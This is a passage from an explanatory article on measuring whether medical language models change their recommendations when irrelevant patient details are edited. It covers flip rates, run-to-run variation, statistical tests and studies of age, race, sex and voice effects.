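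To save memory, the researchers used compressed versions of the models. They repeated the test on eight models at full precision, and most flip rates barely changed. But Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 3% of DiagnosisQA rewrites at full precision, compared with 7% when compressed. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering, and all are far smaller than the leading chatbots, whose flip rates may be higher or lower.

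### Human review

Alkaeed and colleagues used a single clinician, so they could not measure how often clinicians disagree about whether a rewrite has the same meaning. *MedEinst* (2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases that differ in details relevant to the diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs, answering seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the cases were plausible and whether the edit was as small as possible. Of these pairs, 96.1% passed, and the physicians' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers revised or removed the pairs that failed. If the 3,883 unreviewed pairs fail at the same rate, about 150 flawed pairs are still in the set.

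Showing reviewers exactly what changed also helps. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, a clinician saw the original and edited charts with the edits highlighted, and had to judge whether the edited chart was still coherent and give a one-line reason. Highlighting makes a small edit hard to miss, but it may draw attention away from a clue elsewhere in the chart that contradicts the edit.

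### Typing errors, sound-alikes and missing words

Cruder edits don't require a language model, but they still need checking. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used software to add typing errors, replace words with sound-alikes, or delete words. Each type of edit had three levels. The lowest changed 10% of the characters or words, and the highest changed 30% for sound-alikes and 50% for typing errors and deletions.

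One original question asks how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus and overall quality of life". In the edited versions, a typing error turns "discharge" into "dicsharge", a sound-alike turns "in" into "inn", and deletion removes "icterus" and "life". Icterus is the yellow colour of jaundice, and without that word the subject of the question is unclear. A different answer may then be reasonable, so deletions like this do not belong in an invariance test. The sound-alike also breaks the researchers' rule of editing only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

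They tested a GPT model, Llama, and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. All three classified the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. None of these tasks involves advising patients. The results cover 270 scenarios, each a combination of model, task, edit, level and scoring method.

| Change in score after the edit | Scenarios |
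|---|---|
| Rose | 38 (14.07%) |
| Fell by less than 5% | 113 (41.85%) |
| Fell by 5% to 50% | 104 (38.52%) |
| Fell by more than 50% | 15 (5.56%) |

Twelve of the 15 worst drops involved GPT. Deletion was the most harmful edit, while typing errors and sound-alikes had similar, milder effects. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models are quite robust to common errors, but the evidence is weaker than 270 scenarios might suggest. In the two sorting tasks, each set of four scenarios uses the same answers, scored in four ways. The scores are also averages, which can hide changes in individual answers.

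A higher score is not always an improvement either. In one dataset, the correct label for an abstract about gallbladder cancer is "digestive system disease". A model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is reasonable but was counted as wrong. When the edits damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label and its score went up. An invariance test would record this as a flip, but a reviewer should have rejected the edit because it damaged the most important words in the abstract.

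## Measuring a change and separating it from chance

Once reviewers have approved an edit, the tester runs the model on both versions and needs a number for how much its answers changed. The simplest is the flip rate. With *N* cases, it is

flip rate = (cases in which the two answers differ) / *N*

If the recommendation changes in 40 of 200 pairs of vignettes, the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate counts small and large changes equally and doesn't measure how close the model came to changing its other answers.

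### Other measures of change

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the whole set of answer probabilities. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ before the edit and *q*ᵢ after it, the divergence is

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Two edits discussed earlier lowered the probability of rest at home from 0.51 to 0.49 and from 0.95 to 0.55. If the emergency department is the only other option, their divergences are:

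0.51 to 0.49: 0.51 ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.51) ≈ 0.0008

0.95 to 0.55: 0.95 ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45) ≈ 0.41

The drop from 0.95 is about 500 times larger by this measure, even though only the smaller change flips the answer at temperature 0. One drawback of the divergence is that it depends on direction, so going from 0.55 to 0.95 gives 0.69 instead of 0.41. Another is that it is infinite if the edit reduces an option's probability to exactly zero.

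The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each set of probabilities with the average of the two. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, used it to test three models on six invented emergencies, with 21 phrasings of the instructions. At the last stage of each case, rephrasing changed the model's top action in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its general instructions. Under the standard instructions, the action probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss 20B shifted by almost the same distance at that stage (0.327 and 0.329), but their top actions changed in 47% and 58% of comparisons, respectively.

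Those models wrote their probabilities as part of the answer, and such numbers may not match the probabilities the software uses to pick tokens, or even the rest of the answer. At the last stage, the action that Gemma 3 12B named as its first choice had its highest stated probability only about 40% of the time.

For yes-or-no decisions, testers often report the change in the average treatment rate, which is the share of patients for whom the model recommends treatment. This shows whether an edit leads to more or less care overall, but flips in opposite directions cancel out. Mutual information measures how well the answer before the edit predicts the answer after it:

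MI = Σ *P*(*a*,*b*) ln [*P*(*a*,*b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

*P*(*a*,*b*) is the share of pairs with answer *a* before the edit and *b* after it, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the overall shares of those answers. The sum runs over all combinations of *a* and *b*. The table applies three of the measures to 100 patients. In every row except the last, the model recommends treatment for 50 of them before the edit.

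| Effect of the edit | Flip rate | Change in treatment rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer changes | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 patients lose treatment and 10 gain it | 20% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 20 patients gain treatment | 20% | +20 points | 0.27 |
| Every answer reverses | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| No answer changes, and the model treats all 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information is misleading in the last two rows. It is as high when every answer reverses as when none does, and it is zero for a model that never flips because it recommends treatment for everyone. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, used mutual information to compare models with clinicians because average treatment rates had not shown the models' inconsistency. But the models they tested hardly ever recommended self-management, which limits how high mutual information can be. A model that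 recommends self-management for 2% of patients can't score above 0.10, even if it never flips.

### Run-to-run variation

All of these measures can show a change when the tester has changed nothing. Suppose a model recommends rest at home on 90% of its runs on the ankle vignette and the emergency department on the other 10%. Two runs on exactly the same text then disagree this often:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

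A flip rate of 18% across many such cases would therefore not be evidence that the edit had any effect. With more than two options, the expected disagreement is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ².

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how much a model's decisions vary when the input stays the same. The model worked through each case in steps, from judging urgency and ordering tests to prescribing and writing up the visit. The researchers ran it ten times on the identical text of each of 16 invented vignettes, which gives 45 pairs of runs per vignette to compare on each decision. Across six yes-or-no decisions, the two runs disagreed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

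The main model disagreed with itself in 2.2% of pairs on moving the patient to intensive care and in 17.9% on advising caution with a controlled drug. The researchers had given the model no criteria for advising caution, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. Five other models disagreed with themselves in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs, and neither size nor vendor explained the order. A tester therefore can't use one model's rate for another. The number of vignettes also matters, since an earlier trial with only four put the main model's rate at 13.6%.

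Temperature 0 removes this variation completely for some models but not for others. Three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same answers on every run. The model gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a company's servers, still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons, down from about 10% at temperature 1. Its probabilities can differ slightly between runs because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order depends on what else the server is processing.

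Taking the majority answer of five runs also helps, and it lowered the main model's disagreement from 8.7% to 5.3%. But results based on majority answers apply to a system that takes a vote. If patients will get a single sampled answer, the tester needs to know how much single answers vary.

Variation can be large on real patient records too. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find problems with their medicines and propose changes. They ran it ten times per patient, and a second model scored each review from 0 to 1 by how well it matched a clinician's assessment.

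Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had highly consistent output, defined as a standard deviation below 0.1 in their scores. The average standard deviation was 0.192, and the gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55. Little of this variation came from the scoring model, whose standard deviation averaged 0.041. The scores may understate it, because two quite different reviews can match the clinician's assessment equally well.

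Whether the model raised any problem at all depended less on chance, at least for some patients. When it flagged a patient on one run, it did so again 96.4% of the time. But when it found nothing to change, it found nothing again on a further run only 62.9% of the time, so a clinician who relied on a single run could be reassured by a result that often wouldn't recur.

### The excess flip rate

The tester estimates how much of a flip rate is due to the edit by subtracting the rate at which repeated runs on the same input disagree. If answers flip in 25% of pairs and repeated runs disagree 18% of the time, the excess flip rate is 7 percentage points.

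The repeats should cover both versions, because an edit can make a model more or less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why for a yes-or-no answer. If the probability of "yes" is *p* before the edit and *q* after it, then

expected flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The term in square brackets is the average run-to-run disagreement for the two versions, and (*p* − *q*)² is the excess. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that the model recommends rest at home from 0.9 to 0.7. The expected flip rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. Repeated runs disagree 18% of the time before the edit and 42% after it, or 30% on average, which leaves an excess of 4 points. A tester who repeated only the original would calculate an excess of 34 − 18 = 16 points. If the edit had instead raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the same method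 would give 34 − 42 = −8 points.

Because the formula squares the shift, small shifts add little to the expected flip rate. An edit that changes a probability by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point, so an excess near zero doesn't show that the edit had no effect. Running each version many times and comparing the probabilities directly is more informative, but a tester needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% on a single vignette.

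Testers can reduce the noise with less computation by fixing the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex changed, and compared answers produced with the same seed. Matching seeds lowers the flip rate, so a tester who compares that rate with the disagreement between runs on different seeds may underestimate the edit's effect. Young and Matthews therefore also compared the versions across different seeds. Two of their 17 models did not use the seed.

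Free-text advice needs another approach, because two replies can differ in wording but recommend the same thing. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) defines sensitivity as the difference between the distributions of a model's outputs before and after an edit. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) estimates that difference by sampling repeated responses and converting them to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then compares the edit's effect with the ordinary variation between responses. This method has the same weakness as checking rewrites by similarity, because texts with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

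### Control edits

To check whether even a trivial edit would change a model's answer, testers need a control edit, a small change of wording that carries no information about the patient. Repeated runs on the same text cannot show this.

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, ran a test with 100 MedQA questions. Two medical experts had confirmed that the answers did not depend on sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The researchers removed these details from every question and then added them back in different combinations. As a control, they replaced "patient" with "person" in the first sentence, which changed 2% of the answers of two small medical models, QAGNN and BioLinkBERT. Describing the patient as a homosexual woman changed 23% of BioLinkBERT's answers, 21 percentage points more than the control did.

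The gap between 2% and 23% is too large to be explained by sensitivity to trivial edits alone, but the comparison is rough. Two changed answers in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and 23% was the highest result among dozens of combinations. The control also replaced only a single word, while the demographic edits added words and changed pronouns. A control of the same length would be fairer. Bellibatlu and colleagues include one in their testing software, which replaces the demographic detail with a sham attribute.

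The study also shows that the change in accuracy can fail to reflect how many answers flipped. When the researchers described the patient as male, six of QAGNN's answers changed. Three went from wrong to right, one from right to wrong, and two from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by 2 points. Describing the patient as White also changed six answers, but four went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 4 points.

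### Telling instability from bias

Suppose a tester changes the patient from a man to a woman in 200 vignettes, and 40 treatment recommendations flip. The flip rate is 20%, regardless of which way the recommendations change. If 20 women lose treatment that the men were offered and 20 gain it, the model is unstable, but the flips favor neither sex. If 30 lose treatment and only 10 gain it, the model may be biased against women.

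McNemar's test compares the two directions:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

The calculation leaves out the 160 pairs that stayed the same. If flips were equally likely in both directions, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 30–10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The statistic is 0 for the 20–20 split.

This test still works when a model's answers vary from run to run. If the edit has no effect, a random flip is equally likely to go either way. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that one run of each version is therefore enough, provided that there are many separate vignettes. But the test misses effects that cancel out. If a model gives women less treatment than men for chest pain and more for migraine, the flips could split 20–20 even though the model is unfair in both conditions.

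Running the same vignettes more times can't make up for having too few of them. Young and Matthews had six pain cases of their own. If an edit has no effect, the average difference in each case is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the chance that all six point the same way is 2/2⁶, or about 3%. That is the lowest p-value six cases can give in this test. The researchers were making seven comparisons at a time, which requires a threshold of about 0.7% for the strongest result, so no number of repeated runs could have produced a significant finding. They therefore relied mainly on 50 cases written by a clinician.

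The researchers made 1,386 comparisons across both sets of cases and 24 combinations of model and settings. About 69 would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. After the researchers corrected for this, no differences remained statistically significant.

A result like that may only mean that the test was too small. The smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

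2.80 × *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of independent pairs. With *s* = 0.5 and 30 pairs, this is 0.26, so the study could easily miss a 20-point difference in how often two groups receive a strong painkiller. Young and Matthews also asked whether their results were precise enough to rule out differences that would matter. For pain ratings they were, since every difference was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid prescriptions, their first experiment could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

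### Scores that seem to move

When the output is a number, such as a risk score, an edit can appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a tester runs the original and edited versions five times each, takes the absolute difference between their mean scores for each patient, and averages these differences over all patients. Absolute differences are never negative, so random differences don't cancel out in the average.

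If the scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the difference between two five-run means has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/5) ≈ 0.63*σ*. The average absolute size of such a difference is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation:

0.63*σ* × 0.80 ≈ 0.5*σ*

So an edit with no effect appears to move the score by half a standard deviation on average. Including more patients makes this average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. At the average standard deviation in the NHS study, the apparent shift would be about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any test of whether scores shift needs this baseline, including the one in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), which adds clinically insignificant details to see whether a patient's predicted risk of hospitalisation stays the same.

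Keeping the minus signs solves the problem, but the result describes only the average change across patients. Normand and colleagues added a line to each patient's record giving their ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and ran each version three times. The mean scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. Overall quality was therefore about the same for all three ethnicities, but the reviews of individual patients could still have changed considerably.

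### What a flip proves

If each case has exactly one right answer and the edit does not change it, every flipped pair contains at least one wrong answer. A flip rate therefore sets a minimum for the error rate. In *N* pairs there are 2*N* answers, and if a share *F* of the pairs flip, at least *FN* answers are wrong:

average error rate ≥ *FN*/2*N* = *F*/2

With 40 flips in 200 pairs, at least 40 of the 400 answers (10%) are wrong. The tester should use the full flip rate, without subtracting run-to-run variation, because a wrong answer that comes from random sampling is still wrong. The rule also works without an edit. If a model recommends rest at home on 90% of its runs, two runs give different answers 18% of the time, so the error rate must be at least 9%. If rest at home is the right answer, the error rate is 10%.

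The true error rate can be much higher than this minimum. QAGNN's six flips after the word "male" prove an error rate of at least 3%, but the model was wrong on about 59% of those questions.

The rule fails if a case has several acceptable answers. For a slightly worse sprain, rest at home and an appointment this week might both be reasonable, and a model that alternates between them makes no mistake. Testers can ask clinicians to list the acceptable answers for each case, then count only the flips that include an answer outside the list. The other flips still matter for fairness, for example if men usually get the stronger of two acceptable painkillers and women the weaker one. The rule also fails if the edit was clinically relevant, because both answers may then be right.

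### Why close calls flip

The same small shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, can flip one answer and leave another almost unchanged. If an edit lowers the log-odds of the answer "rest at home" by 0.2, it multiplies the odds of that answer by *e*^−0.2 ≈ 0.82.

Starting at 52%: the odds fall from 1.08 to 0.89, and the probability becomes 47%

Starting at 95%: the odds fall from 19 to 15.6, and the probability becomes 94%

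At temperature 0, the edit changes the answer of the model that started at 52% but not that of the model that started at 95%. Changing the second model's answer would require lowering its log-odds by 2.9, about 15 times as much as this edit does.

Random variation is greatest when the options are almost equally likely, so disagreement between runs tends to come from a few cases. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main experiment, 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision produced the same answer on all ten runs, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21.

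A flip rate depends on the choice of vignettes as well as on the model. Two testers could apply the same edit to the same model and get very different rates if one chose clear cases and the other borderline ones. To compare two models, a tester has to use the same vignettes for both. Even then, one model may have a higher flip rate just because it is less confident, though the edits shift its probabilities no further than the other model's.

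But a model can be unsure about a case that doctors find clear. If physicians agree that the man with the mild sprain can rest at home, a model that gives this answer a probability of only 52% is too uncertain even before anyone edits his age. Using clinician-stable cases helps to separate this kind of uncertainty from real medical doubt.

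## Changes of age and other demographic details

How much a patient's age affects a model's answer depends largely on the task. In one experiment, changing patients' ages shifted predictions of how long they would stay in intensive care more than changing their sex or ethnicity did. In another, researchers changed details such as the age, sex, race or country of patients in 52 invented cases, and the diagnosis never changed.

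### Length of stay in intensive care

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues edited the age, sex and ethnicity of 1,001 intensive-care patients. They divided adult ages into four bands (18–35, 36–55, 56–75 and 76–91) and drew five new ages at random from each band, which made 20 edited versions per patient and 20,020 in total. A 64-year-old might become 66 in one version and 22 in another. Each patient also had four alternative ethnicities and one alternative sex, which added 4,004 ethnicity edits and 1,001 sex edits.

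Eight models then chose among four ranges for the length of the patient's stay, from 24–38 hours up to 113 hours or more. The researchers recorded whether the most probable range changed. They also calculated an expected stay by multiplying each range's probability by the average stay of real patients in that range and adding the results.

Changing a patient's age affected the expected length of stay most, and the models generally predicted longer stays for older patients. Changing sex or ethnicity had a smaller effect, but still changed the most probable range in up to 23% of cases. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for women and for White and Asian patients.

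A small average shift can go together with a high flip rate. Suppose the four ranges average 31, 49, 82 and 220 hours, and an edit moves one percentage point of probability from the second range to the third. The expected stay rises by only 20 minutes:

0.01 × (82 − 49) = 0.33 hours

If the second range had led the third by 30.5% to 30%, that is enough to flip the answer. An edit that moves five points from the shortest range to the longest adds far more:

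0.05 × (220 − 31) ≈ 9.5 hours

But it flips nothing if the third range had a comfortable lead and keeps it.

Many of the models' choices in this experiment were probably close calls. The models chose the right range 23% to 31% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 29% after training on the same few details, so those details may not be enough for anyone to predict the length of stay well. Most of the flips therefore replaced one poor guess with another. They still matter for fairness, because changing a patient's stated ethnicity sometimes changed the model's guess.

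The researchers report no repeated runs, but random sampling shouldn't explain the flips because they compared the most probable answers. Field order might explain some flips in the short templates, since the researchers shuffled the fields and don't state whether an edited template kept the order of its original. They also don't say whether the 23% comes from templates or full notes. The difference could be large, because edits to vital signs flipped an average of 29% of the length-of-stay answers in templates and 3.4% in full notes.

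### Which age shifts are justified

Some of the age effect is legitimate. Older patients tend to recover more slowly, so a model that gave the same prediction at 22 and at 85 would be ignoring useful information. But the right prediction need not rise steadily with age, because patients who die early or choose less aggressive treatment leave intensive care sooner.

Hospital records could show how large the effect of age should be. If patients in their eighties stay six hours longer on average than otherwise similar patients in their fifties, a model that adds five hours is about right and one that adds 40 hours adds too much. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues set an expected direction for changes in vital signs but not for changes in age, so their results show which models respond most to age but not which respond correctly.

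Small edits to age, such as 64 to 66, come closest to a test of invariance. The published results group the edits by the patient's new age band, so they combine a change from 64 to 66 with one from 22 to 66. To find out whether a two-year difference changes the answer, a tester would have to separate the edits by size and exclude those that cross a clinical threshold.

### Fifty-two cases in which no diagnosis changed

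*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025) reports the opposite result. Subedi wrote 52 scenarios covering 39 conditions, from heart attacks and strokes to the common cold, and made four versions of each. The versions differed in demographic details that should not affect the diagnosis, and in the wording of the complaint, medical history and examination. Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o diagnosed every version three times, which gave 624 answers per model. Each model gave the same diagnosis in all 12 of its answers to each scenario.

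The repeats served as a control. Neither model ever gave conflicting answers across repeats, which is surprising because both ran through public chat interfaces, where some random variation is normal. Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model gave conflicting answers across repeats in 8.7% of comparisons.

The most likely explanation is that the scenarios were easy. They listed symptoms, vital signs, examination findings and the results of tests such as heart tracings and blood tests. In cases this clear, the diagnosis would change only if the model's probabilities shifted a lot, whereas in the intensive-care test a tiny shift could change the answer.

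The answer format also hid some changes. Subedi asked for a final diagnosis with no explanation, and counted synonyms such as "acid reflux" and "gastroesophageal reflux disease" as the same. A model that diagnosed a heart attack at both 45 and 75 passed, even if it would have recommended different treatments. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues asked for a prediction that depends more directly on age, and used patient ages from 18 to 91.

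The contrast between 23% and zero also exaggerates the disagreement, because 23% is the highest figure that Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues found across eight models, while Subedi tested only two. Fifty-two scenarios is also a small sample. A model that changed its diagnosis in 6% of such scenarios would still have about a 4% chance of showing no change in 52 of them (0.94⁵² ≈ 0.04). Because Subedi doesn't report how many versions changed the age, or by how much, the result is weak evidence about the effect of any particular size of age edit.

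Both models were less consistent when other irrelevant details were added. Subedi added remarks to ten of the scenarios, such as that the patient collected vintage teacups, without changing the medical facts. Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of the ten and ChatGPT in three. Subedi ran each version only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain the changes because both models had previously given consistent diagnoses every time.

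### Age heard in a voice

A model that accepts speech may respond to a patient's age even if nobody states it. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested this with 170 patient descriptions, read aloud by software in synthetic copies of real voices. Six of the speakers were in their twenties and six were 60 or older, with equal numbers of men and women. Six models received the recordings and decided whether each patient needed surgery. They either answered directly or reasoned in steps, naming the likely disease before deciding on surgery.

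The table gives the percentage of answers that recommended surgery.

| Model | Direct answer, young voice | Direct answer, old voice | With reasoning, young voice | With reasoning, old voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 85.3 | 73.5 | 23.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 25.8 | 22.6 |
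| DeSTA2.5 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 22.6 | 20.9 |

The difference between young and old voices was statistically significant for four of the six models when they answered directly and for five when they reasoned first. The average gap hardly changed (4.0 and 3.7 percentage points, calculated from the table), but reasoning reversed the direction of the gap for two models. By contrast, the gap between male and female speakers was significant for three models when they answered directly and for none when they reasoned first.

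Each gap between these average rates also sets a minimum for the flip rate. If Qwen2.5-Omni 3B recommends surgery 11.8 percentage points more often for young voices, at least 11.8% of its answers must differ when an old voice reads the same case.

Age can be a good reason to decide against surgery, since frailty makes operations riskier and is more common in old age. But a voice is weak evidence of frailty, and a hoarse 40-year-old may sound older than a fit 70-year-old. When Tam and Chen asked the models to identify the speaker's age group, five of them were right only 57% to 66% of the time, and GPT-4o mini was never right.

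The models may also have misheard the older voices. Transcription software got 8.9% of words wrong in those recordings, compared with 6.1% for the young voices, and the older voices took eight seconds longer on average to read a description. A misheard symptom could change the decision even if the model inferred nothing about age.

Other changes to the input affected the model's recommendations far more than the speaker's age did. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B recommended surgery for 97.6% of patients when given the original text, 75.3% when given the recordings, and 14.8% when given automatic transcripts of the recordings, although the transcripts differed from the original in only about 6% of words. It is hard to attribute an 11.8-point gap between two sets of voices to age when the model is this unstable.

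Tam and Chen report no repeated runs on the same recording. Their significance test also treats every answer as independent, although each case and each voice appears many times, so one unusual voice among the six older speakers could influence the result. Comparing the young voices with each other would be a useful control. If decisions differ as often between two speakers of the same age and sex as between a young and an old speaker, the cause is probably something other than age.

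### Race and sex on dental X-rays

For race and sex, the effects in recent models are often small, so a good control matters even more. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every X-ray came with the same short case, about a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of intermittent pain at the back of the mouth. Only the patient's race and sex changed, in ten combinations. The models returned a diagnosis, a treatment plan, and several scores, such as how invasive the treatment should be.

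Two further versions served as controls, one listing race and sex as "Not stated" and the other leaving out both fields. With 12 versions of each image and three models, the researchers collected 25,380 answers, all at temperature 0. They did not run any prompt twice, but comparing the two controls shows how much answers change when the wording changes without adding demographic information.

In the table, the "race and sex" rows give the share of answers that changed when the researchers replaced "Not stated" with a particular race and sex. The "empty fields" rows, calculated from the published counts, give the share of images on which the two controls disagreed.

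| Model and edit | Invasiveness of treatment | Prognosis | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, race and sex | 8.2% | 0.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, empty fields | 11.1% | 0.6% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, race and sex | 1.9% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, empty fields | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, race and sex | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, empty fields | 5.2% | 6.0% | 6.5% |

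Removing two empty fields changed the answers about as often as naming the patient's race and sex did, so most of the changes in the "race and sex" rows probably come from general sensitivity to the prompt or from the small variation that can remain at temperature 0.

However, the changes tended in one direction for some racial groups. Saravi and colleagues compared each racial group's average score with that of White patients on the same images. Across these three outcomes, 13 of 36 comparisons were significant at the 1% level, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis and Asian patients a slightly better one. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients, and Gemini did so for Black patients.

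The largest shift in prognosis or treatment was 0.055 of a category, in Claude's prognosis for Black patients compared with White patients. This is an average, since each score is a whole number from 1 to 5. If the changes were mostly single steps, about 55 more prognoses per 1,000 X-rays moved down a step than up. That is hard to notice in one clinic, but in a system that handles millions of images it would affect tens of thousands of patients.

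The effects of sex were smaller, and their direction varied by model. Claude gave women a slightly better prognosis than men, Gemini gave them a slightly worse one, and GPT-5.4's prognoses did not differ significantly by sex.

The models disagreed with each other much more than they responded to race or sex. When race and sex were "Not stated", Gemini's main diagnosis was an impacted tooth for 85.1% of images and GPT-5.4's for 83.8%, while Claude gave that diagnosis for 2.6% and deep decay for 82%. Saravi and colleagues did not score the diagnoses, but experts had already annotated the images, marking an impacted tooth in only 36% and deep decay in 45.5%. If those annotations are right, Gemini and GPT-5.4 were wrong on nearly half of the X-rays and Claude on more than a third, so a dentist would have good reason to distrust all three even if their answers depend little on race.

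### Race and sex in pain treatment

Doctors in the United States have often treated pain less fully in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients, which makes pain a good test for bias that models may have learned. Young and Matthews asked models to rate a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and to decide on an opioid. They varied the patient's race (four groups) and sex (two), either stating them directly ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or implying them through a name such as Lakisha Washington. They kept the age in each case the same.

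In a trial run, the vignettes included the patient's own rating, such as "9/10", and the models often just copied it. Two of the four models did so in every answer, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A test with these vignettes would have found almost no effect of race, because the models had hardly any judgement left to make. The researchers replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved, such as pacing and grimacing.

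The first experiment compared two kinds of disagreement over whether to recommend a strong opioid. One was between repeated runs on the same prompt, and the other was between runs for a White man and runs for a patient of another race or sex. In both cases the runs had different random seeds, so the comparison is fair.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Different race or sex | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
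| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.2 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 1.6 points |

Nearly all of the flips would have happened without any edit. Gemma's excess of 1.4 points could just as well be chance, since there were only six cases. If it is real, though, it corresponds to a typical shift in probability of about 12 percentage points in a single case, up or down, because the excess depends on squared shifts (√0.014 ≈ 0.12).

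In the second experiment, which added the 50 clinician-written cases, changing the patient's race or sex again altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the prompt did, by a median of half a percentage point and at most 4.2 points. No difference remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six did after a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than a White man. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

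Gemma rated the pain of White men slightly lower than that of every other group, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men. The average rating was 7.67 for Greg Baker, 7.77 for Todd Walsh, and between 7.73 and 7.83 for all the other names. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the researchers could have reported the effect of that one name as a bias against White men.

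The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more. For the same White male patients, Gemma recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. A full-precision copy of Gemma on a company's servers recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, although the two copies also used different software.

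This result is compatible with the one from the dental X-rays. Saravi and colleagues had 705 images, enough to detect shifts of a few hundredths of a category, while Young and Matthews had 50 cases and could easily have missed effects that small. Together, the two studies suggest that naming a patient's race or sex in a short prompt now has little average effect on these decisions, and that the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

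The effect may be larger for other decisions. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five commercial models. These figures count all changed answers, including any that changed because of run-to-run variation.

### Homelessness and insurance

There is less evidence on a patient's social circumstances, and it is harder to judge whether they are irrelevant. If the man with the sprained ankle is homeless, he can't rest at home, so the right advice may change even though his injury is the same. Income can also matter when a patient can't afford the drug a model would otherwise recommend. A tester could avoid this problem by asking only for the diagnosis, which housing and income usually shouldn't affect.

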